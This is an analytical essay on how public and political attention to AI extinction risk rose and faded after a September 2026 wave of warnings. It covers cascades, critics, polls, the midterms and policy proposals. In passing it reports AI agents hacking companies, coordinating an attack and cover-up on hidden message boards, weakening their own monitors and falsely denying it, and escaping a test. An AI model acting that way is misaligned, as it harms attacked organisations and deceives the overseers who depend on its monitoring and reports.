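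The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a "preference cascade", in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves start to voice it once they see others doing so. This fits Coxon's claim that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. But insiders had already voiced such views publicly, so the bigger news was that millions of people found out about them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that Hinton had put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent and Musk as high as 20, while Amodei had given a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly".

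AI had also become more capable and had begun to misbehave in ways that journalists could describe. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, recounts what he calls a "cockroach summer". After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic revealed that its own agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta revealed that its agents had hacked one. In late August, independent researchers published a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack. They found that about 1,200 agents had planned the attack and a cover-up on secret message boards the agents had built. One of the researchers, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

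This explanation fits the timing best, because the report came out less than two weeks before Coxon resigned, and Leike and Sharma had nothing comparable to point to. But few of the people who saw his post are likely to have read 91 pages about software agents, and Coxon told *Wired* that he did not want to focus too much on the attack. The incidents probably had most of their effect by making lab staff more willing to speak and reporters more willing to listen to them.

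Organised publicity helped too. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared his first post within 15 minutes. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, describes this as apparently coordinated, while Paddo regards it as an ordinary press embargo. Either way, planning can't explain much of why these warnings had a much greater effect than Yudkowsky and Soares's book did a year earlier, because organised supporters had promoted the book too.

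Chance may explain much of the rest. If a post gets slightly more replies than usual in its first minutes, X may show it to more people, who reply in turn, so a small early advantage can become an enormous one. The events of the summer and the confirmation from Anthropic's staff help explain why a warning in September drew a large audience, but not why it drew 169 million views instead of 20 million.

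### Availability cascades

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe a related process they call an "availability cascade". Somebody makes a striking claim in public, and other people repeat it. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, so a claim they have heard many times seems more plausible to them, and some of them repeat it in turn. Others take the number of people endorsing the claim as evidence for it, or go along with it to avoid looking foolish or callous. Journalists and politicians respond to the interest, which spreads the claim further.

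Economists have a simple model of how copying other people can go wrong, called an information cascade. Suppose people take turns to say whether a claim is true. Each has a private hint that is right 60 percent of the time, and each has heard everyone who spoke before. (If the evidence is evenly balanced, a speaker goes by her own hint.) Once one answer is two ahead, the next speaker does best to repeat it, even if her own hint points the other way. So does everyone after her. The chance that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is

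0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 31 percent

The figure stays at 31 percent whether a hundred people speak or a million, because those who copy add no information. In this model, a million people who agree are no more reliable than two people whose separate hints agree.

The same calculation shows that the crowd is right 69 percent of the time. Lichtenberg stresses that Kuran and Sunstein's theory doesn't require the original claim to be false, and a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Fear of fallout spread from person to person in the 1950s, when milk did contain strontium-90, while fear of grey goo spread among writers and officials although the self-replicating machines never existed. Coxon's 169 million views therefore do not make his claim any more credible than Sharma's, and calling the response a cascade does not refute his claim.

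Opinions are stronger evidence when people form them independently. Hubinger, Marks and Benton had worked on these systems, so their agreement is better evidence than thousands of reposts. But they worked for the same company and had probably read many of the same arguments, so their views were not fully independent. Their probability estimates are also uncertain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes Hinton as telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

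### The critics

One group of critics thought the warnings distracted people from harm that AI companies were already doing. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru had argued this since the pause letter of 2023. In September 2026, Zitron (2026) complained in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands* that Coxon had not mentioned the suicides and shootings in which ChatGPT had allegedly played a part, or the gas turbines that pollute Black neighbourhoods near a data centre. The journalist Karl Bode (2026) argued more broadly in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that America's regulators no longer functioned, and that the press had spent a week on doomsday while barely using words such as "corruption" and "deregulation".

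Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that headlines about extinction don't make people worry less about present harms. The demands that followed Coxon's posts addressed these harms too. Van Hollen's testing regime could catch a chatbot that encourages suicide as well as one that escapes its laboratory, and Futrelle, one of the most alarmed commentators, wanted aggressive regulation. Bode is right, though, that a news programme has a fixed length, and interviews with Coxon took up time that might have gone to a report on regulators.

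Other critics suspected that the warnings were marketing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that wants investors to believe in a $30 trillion market may benefit from talk of a technology powerful enough to end the world. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but his main objection was that an industry should not police itself.

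The science writer Philip Ball made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone lying. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October article in *Prospect*, he argued that the AI industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate. For years it had promoted a myth of brilliant men who create things beyond ordinary understanding, and some of those men had come to believe it. Journalists therefore assumed that the people who made the technology must know best. When Hinton told a BBC presenter that a 10 percent chance of extinction was not unreasonable, she replied only, "Wow. Oh my god."

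Coxon's warning doesn't look like marketing. He wrote that it was not a "marketing stunt", he accused his own employer of recklessness, and paddo reports that he left before he had earned any shares. A company also wouldn't normally have its head of alignment admit, in the weeks before a share sale, that it had no plan for controlling its future product. None of this refutes Ball's argument, since sincere people can be wrong about what they build. But his argument would only justify asking the builders harder questions, not ignoring them, because they are also the most likely to see a problem first.

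A third complaint was that the alarm was a panic with little substance. Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had not said what people were supposed to do. She added, in a passage Zitron quotes, that he had produced no screenshots, emails or specific examples of leaders ignoring danger. Critics also questioned his experience. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in a reply reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), was surprised that he could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Bode says he had been at Anthropic for four months, and paddo says he joined in July. By any of these accounts, he had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI.

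Coxon's posts offered little evidence, but the case did not depend on him. The report on the Hugging Face attack gave the detailed evidence that Forlini wanted, and Christiano and Amodei explained their reasoning at length. Zitron may be right to blame the attack on badly programmed software and the people responsible for it, but software that attacks targets nobody chose is dangerous whoever is to blame. Bode insists that software has not gained human awareness, but the warnings did not depend on it being aware. Coxon, Christiano and Amodei were worried about what AI systems can do, and a system can break into a computer without being aware of anything.

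In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, the British writer M. F. Robbins (2026) argued that the fear was confined to an elite. He was responding partly to a letter in which members of the House of Lords, MPs and the Bishop of Hereford had asked the prime minister to ban superintelligence. Some of his friends seemed to believe that an apocalypse was coming, so he looked for signs that the wider public felt the same and found none. People expressed worry when a pollster mentioned the dangers of AI, but the subject had not featured in the Ipsos Issues Index, a survey in which Britons name the country's problems unprompted. He traced the politicians' interest to campaigners with rich American backers.

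That claim is about how often people think about the issue, and people can be concerned about something they rarely think about, as polls on pollution showed. Elites can also act when the public isn't frightened. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when few people were thinking about nuclear weapons. Even so, of all the September criticisms, Robbins's is the most relevant to whether the attention would last, because fear of grey goo was also mainly confined to an elite and faded once that elite lost interest.

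### Forecasts made at the time

Several writers thought they were watching a permanent change. The journalist Derek Thompson announced on 10 September that "the AI safety moment is here". Two days later, Josh of Arc's blog post *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (2026) compared the week with the month before Joe Biden left the 2024 presidential race, when years of pressure had suddenly broken a consensus. Neither writer gave readers a way to test his claim later.

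In a comment that appears at the top of Josh of Arc's post, the writer Claire Berlinski dismissed the episode as "a minor social media brouhaha" and predicted that it would have no effect in Congress. She also expected Trump to do nothing useful, because she thought his administration was relying on an AI boom to hide its economic failures. Her prediction is more about laws than attention, and voters could keep discussing the subject even if Congress failed to act.

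Others were less definite. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) asked whether the labs' agreement was a turning point and noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Axios wrote that alarm was "slowly intensifying" in Washington, but that Americans' existing discontent with AI over jobs, power bills and data centres was a bigger political risk.

Nathan Hamiel considered Coxon's claims preposterous but did not expect the subject to go away. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) complained on 15 September that each time the extinction scenario seems dead, it returns "like a phoenix rising from a sewer". It had already returned after the lulls that followed 2014 and 2023, and after the disappointment of August 2025.

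## What was left of the attention by December 2026

Three months after the warnings of September 2026, most Americans and many Britons were uneasy about AI when pollsters asked about it, but it was still not among the problems that people in either country cared about most.

Polls are the best guide to public attention in these months, because President Trump's renaming of AI inflates counts of news articles about "super intelligence" and Google's figures miss the questions people ask chatbots. EconoTimes reported that on 20 November AI was a favourite subject on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, while Google searches leaned towards bitcoin and property. The public may have lost interest while specialists kept theirs, but people curious about superintelligence could also have asked ChatGPT.

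### Answers to direct questions

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, questioned 2,140 American adults about two weeks after the warnings. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent gave the answer in the title, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. In June, before the warnings, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) had asked a milder question, about AI in daily life. Two other polls asked more directly about danger:

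| Fieldwork | Pollster | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Yahoo and YouGov | Americans | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% at least somewhat likely |
| 22–28 June 2026 | Pew | 3,488 US adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico and Public First | Americans | How much of a risk is AI? | 63% at least a moderate risk |
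| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC | 2,140 US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast |

The increase from 53 to 64 percent in the last column does not establish that fear rose within the year, because each pollster asked a different question. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent could tell YouGov that AI was unlikely to destroy humanity and tell Public First that it was a moderate risk or worse. The AP-NORC question did not mention catastrophe at all. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in that poll, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*) that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

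About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few people would say the opposite, so the figure may be less impressive than it looks. However, respondents did not rate everything on the list as highly. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, which was Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down.

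YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the warnings, but much of the worry was older. A 2025 YouGov survey had already found most Britons concerned that AI could threaten humanity. In May 2026, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* reported that seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects and that one in five expected AI to cause civil unrest.

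Showing whether September changed anyone's mind would require polls that asked the same question in the same way before and after. Our World in Data notes that such data on AI are rare because most surveys capture a single moment. Two of its few sources are repeated YouGov surveys, one about whether workers fear that machines will take their jobs and one about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

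### Pew's series since 2021

Pew's question about daily life is the most useful of the repeated ones, although it concerns AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the percentage of Americans who said they were more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | Under 30 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
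| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The 2021 question used slightly different words, so 2022 is a safer starting point. Nearly all the increase came between the mid-December 2022 survey, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the early August 2023 survey, two months after the statement on extinction. The surveys can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the chatbots.

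If 38 percent is the baseline and 52 percent the peak, 86 percent of the rise in concern about AI remained in 2025 and all of it in 2026. (A yearly survey could have missed a higher peak.) Press attention to superintelligence seems to have fallen considerably during 2024, yet concern about AI barely changed. The 2023 wave of attention therefore left people more worried about AI than before.

Concern also moved in opposite directions by age while the total stayed flat. Between 2023 and 2026 it rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Worry about jobs probably explains part of the rise among the young. In 2024, 61 percent of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and by 2026, 73 percent did. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) also found pessimism about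 jobs and inequality in a survey of 37 countries.

Pew's latest figures come from June 2026, so they can't show the effect of the September warnings. If the pattern of 2023 repeats, concern should be a step higher in the next survey, regardless of what has happened to news coverage by then.

### What people name without a prompt

In September M. F. Robbins had found no sign of AI in the monthly Ipsos Issues Index, which relies on unprompted answers. The next few months were a test of whether that would change. Ipsos' *Immigration remains Britain’s biggest issue* (2026) covers August, Ipsos' *Immigration still seen as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026) covers September, and Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026) covers November:

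| Percentage who named it | August | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 42 | 44 | 37 |
| The economy | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Inflation | 21 | 27 | 37 |
| The fifth-biggest issue | 13 (climate and environment) | 16 (defence and foreign affairs) | 17 (the health service) |

AI was outside the top five each time, so at most 13 percent of people named it in August, 16 percent in September and 17 percent in November. The true figures could be far lower. Ipsos also reports that inflation had the largest increase in September, at six points, so AI gained at most six points in the month of the warnings.

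The September poll may have been too early to show any effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation. Ipsos did its August interviews between the 5th and the 11th, and if it used similar dates in September, many people answered before they could have heard much about it. November is a fairer test, and any gain by then was still too small to put AI in the top five.

In August, when Britain was in the middle of a 37-day heatwave and wildfires were reported across Europe, the share of people who named climate change or the environment rose by five points, to 13 percent. By November climate had dropped out of the top five. If a summer of extreme heat added only five points to this index for a few months, a week of alarming interviews could hardly have added more.

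American surveys give a similar picture. In July, Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. Economic issues came first with 29 percent, followed by government ethics, immigration and healthcare. *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) lists every answer that at least 4 percent gave, and AI is not among them.

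That was before the warnings, but the autumn polls hardly differ. In October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reported that inflation, which had led its list for four years, had become more important to Americans than ever. At the end of the month, Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 3,917 registered voters between 28 September and 4 October. In that survey, 84 percent considered the economy very important to their vote. Their other leading issues ranged from the future of democracy (73 percent) to foreign policy (57 percent) and did not include AI.

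### Why frightened people name other problems

Part of the gap between people's fear of AI and the priority they give it comes from how polls ask about priorities. In May 2026, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts to choose the single issue that Congress should make its top priority. Only 1 percent chose AI, but only 2 percent chose the conflict with Iran, which was already under way. In October, AP-NORC let voters give high priority to as many issues as they liked, and about seven in ten did so for ending the war, according to *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026). The two polls were five months apart and covered different voters, but much of the difference between 2 and 70 percent comes from the format, because people who can choose only one issue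 usually choose one that costs them money.

AI still did badly with the more generous format. On the eve of the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that an AP-NORC survey had put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

A better explanation is that people don't treat the end of the world as a political issue the way they do the price of petrol. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Yet all of foreign policy drew only 4 percent of the answers to Pew's open question in July 2026. Many Americans evidently think nuclear war could wipe out humanity but still want their candidates to talk about other issues.

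Helplessness may be another reason. Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Viewers of *The Day After* felt less able to prevent a nuclear war after the publicity around the film. Someone who feels helpless has little reason to raise the subject with a candidate.

### AI in the November midterms

Voters who wanted to vote on the danger of AI had trouble finding a party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Pew Research Center (2026) had found in July that 51 percent agreed with neither party on AI policy. The September warnings, and Trump's dismissal of them as a hoax, seem to have given the Democrats little advantage.

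Trump's approval rating on AI was 31 percent, with 67 percent disapproving. That was close to his overall approval rating, which Kiley and colleagues put at 30 percent in almost the same week. Most people were probably giving their opinion of Trump rather than of his AI policy, so his opponents could not have gained much by changing the subject to AI.

Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres, by contrast, took a prominent role in major races, and polls suggest this was because many voters opposed them. Kiley and colleagues found that 61 percent of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, while 8 percent liked them. Even among Republicans, three times as many disliked such officials as liked them. EconoTimes cites another poll in which 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Candidates can respond to these views by opposing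 local data centres, and a county board can refuse a building permit, but it can do nothing about superintelligence.

AI mattered in the election of 3 November mainly as an issue of electricity, water and land. A politician who won votes by opposing a data centre learned that the AI industry was unpopular, but not that her voters wanted a ban on superintelligence, even if many of them would have told a pollster they did.

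### Proposals and laws

Governments and companies made many proposals after September. By early December, none of the main ones had become binding law.

The most drastic proposal was a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Congress had not passed it, and Trump, who would have to sign it, did not accept that the danger was real.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He called for a law that would require frontier labs to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. Under his proposals, the government could block dangerous training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, Trump's adviser David Sacks called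 this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was writing rules to suit itself.

Anthropic put some of its own ideas into practice by delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

Abroad, the most concrete result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Paris Call goes further than the Bletchley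 declaration of 2023, which mostly described the danger, but far fewer governments signed it.

Two other plans set dates for future negotiations. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said humans must always keep control of AI. He intends to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. The British government seems to want this agreement before it passes its own AI law, which gives it a reason to delay that law for now.

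These dates could matter more for attention than the texts do. UN climate summits have revived news coverage of climate change for three decades, partly because reporters know the dates in advance. Even if negotiators miss Guterres's November 2027 deadline, journalists will be able to report the failure.

The most surprising document was a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal. It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, considered it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay did not set policy, though China's economic planning agency had said earlier that month that it would speed up AI legislation. But party journals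 do not have to compete for readers with news about petrol prices and the war in Iran, so officials in Beijing who take up the idea could keep working on it after American newspapers have lost interest.

### What keeps renewing attention

With nanotechnology, attention to the worst scenario faded partly because nothing new happened. AI produced new events throughout the autumn.

Some of these were mathematical. On 26 October OpenAI released a proof that solved half of another Clay Mathematics Institute million-dollar problem, this one on the theory behind the strong nuclear force. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859. Most newspaper readers can't follow such proofs, but they can understand that a machine has done something the best mathematicians could not. That makes superintelligence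 easier to believe in, but not necessarily more frightening.

Reports of misbehaviour are closer to what the warnings were about. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. One of those agents then falsely denied it. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt, although the network had no active defenders.

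A single incident can also make news several times. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June. The government did not find out until September, and in November the Australian press was still reporting on the government's plans for a crackdown. Companies tend to investigate incidents before publishing them, so those from late 2026 will probably still be in the news in 2027.

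News of a single event usually fades within weeks, but a steady supply of stories, even small ones, can keep coverage above its old baseline. Between early October and early December, hardly two weeks went by without a famous proof, a serious incident or a new international declaration about AI. None drew an audience close to that of Coxon's posts.

AI products also remind people of superintelligence, though less than their user numbers suggest. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey from February, found that 24 percent of American adults used chatbots every day and 51 percent did not use them at all. The second group mostly hears about AI from other people, and some of their ideas about it come from fiction. When Theusch tried to explain his unease to the Associated Press, he mentioned the 1984 film *The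 Terminator* and said that people could relate to it.

### Signs of fatigue

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reported in July that 42 percent of people in a British study deliberately limited how much they used AI, largely because of worries about privacy and security. In its headline, the university said AI's popularity was starting to wane. This is a loss of enthusiasm, which can happen while attention grows. Someone who avoids chatbots because she distrusts them may well follow news about AI's dangers more closely than someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails.

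YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October, is a better sign that the fear of extinction was losing ground. Half of Britons were using AI every week, and YouGov's summary of the poll singled out concerns about privacy and trust. It didn't mention extinction, though a week of headlines about the end of humanity had appeared only a month earlier. This may only reflect what YouGov chose to ask. Still, a pollster describing the risks of nanotechnology in 2007 also left out grey goo.

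Other news also competed strongly for attention. Kiley and colleagues found that 77 percent of Americans expected the conflict with Iran to last at least another six months. In Britain, the share of people who named inflation rose from 21 percent in August to 37 percent in November. Neither the conflict nor inflation was a reason to think that AI had become safer.

Repetition may reduce public attention to superintelligence more than competing news does. OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had escaped from a test was one of the events that led lab employees to speak out. By October the company was publishing such cases several at a time, and readers could reasonably start to see them as routine.
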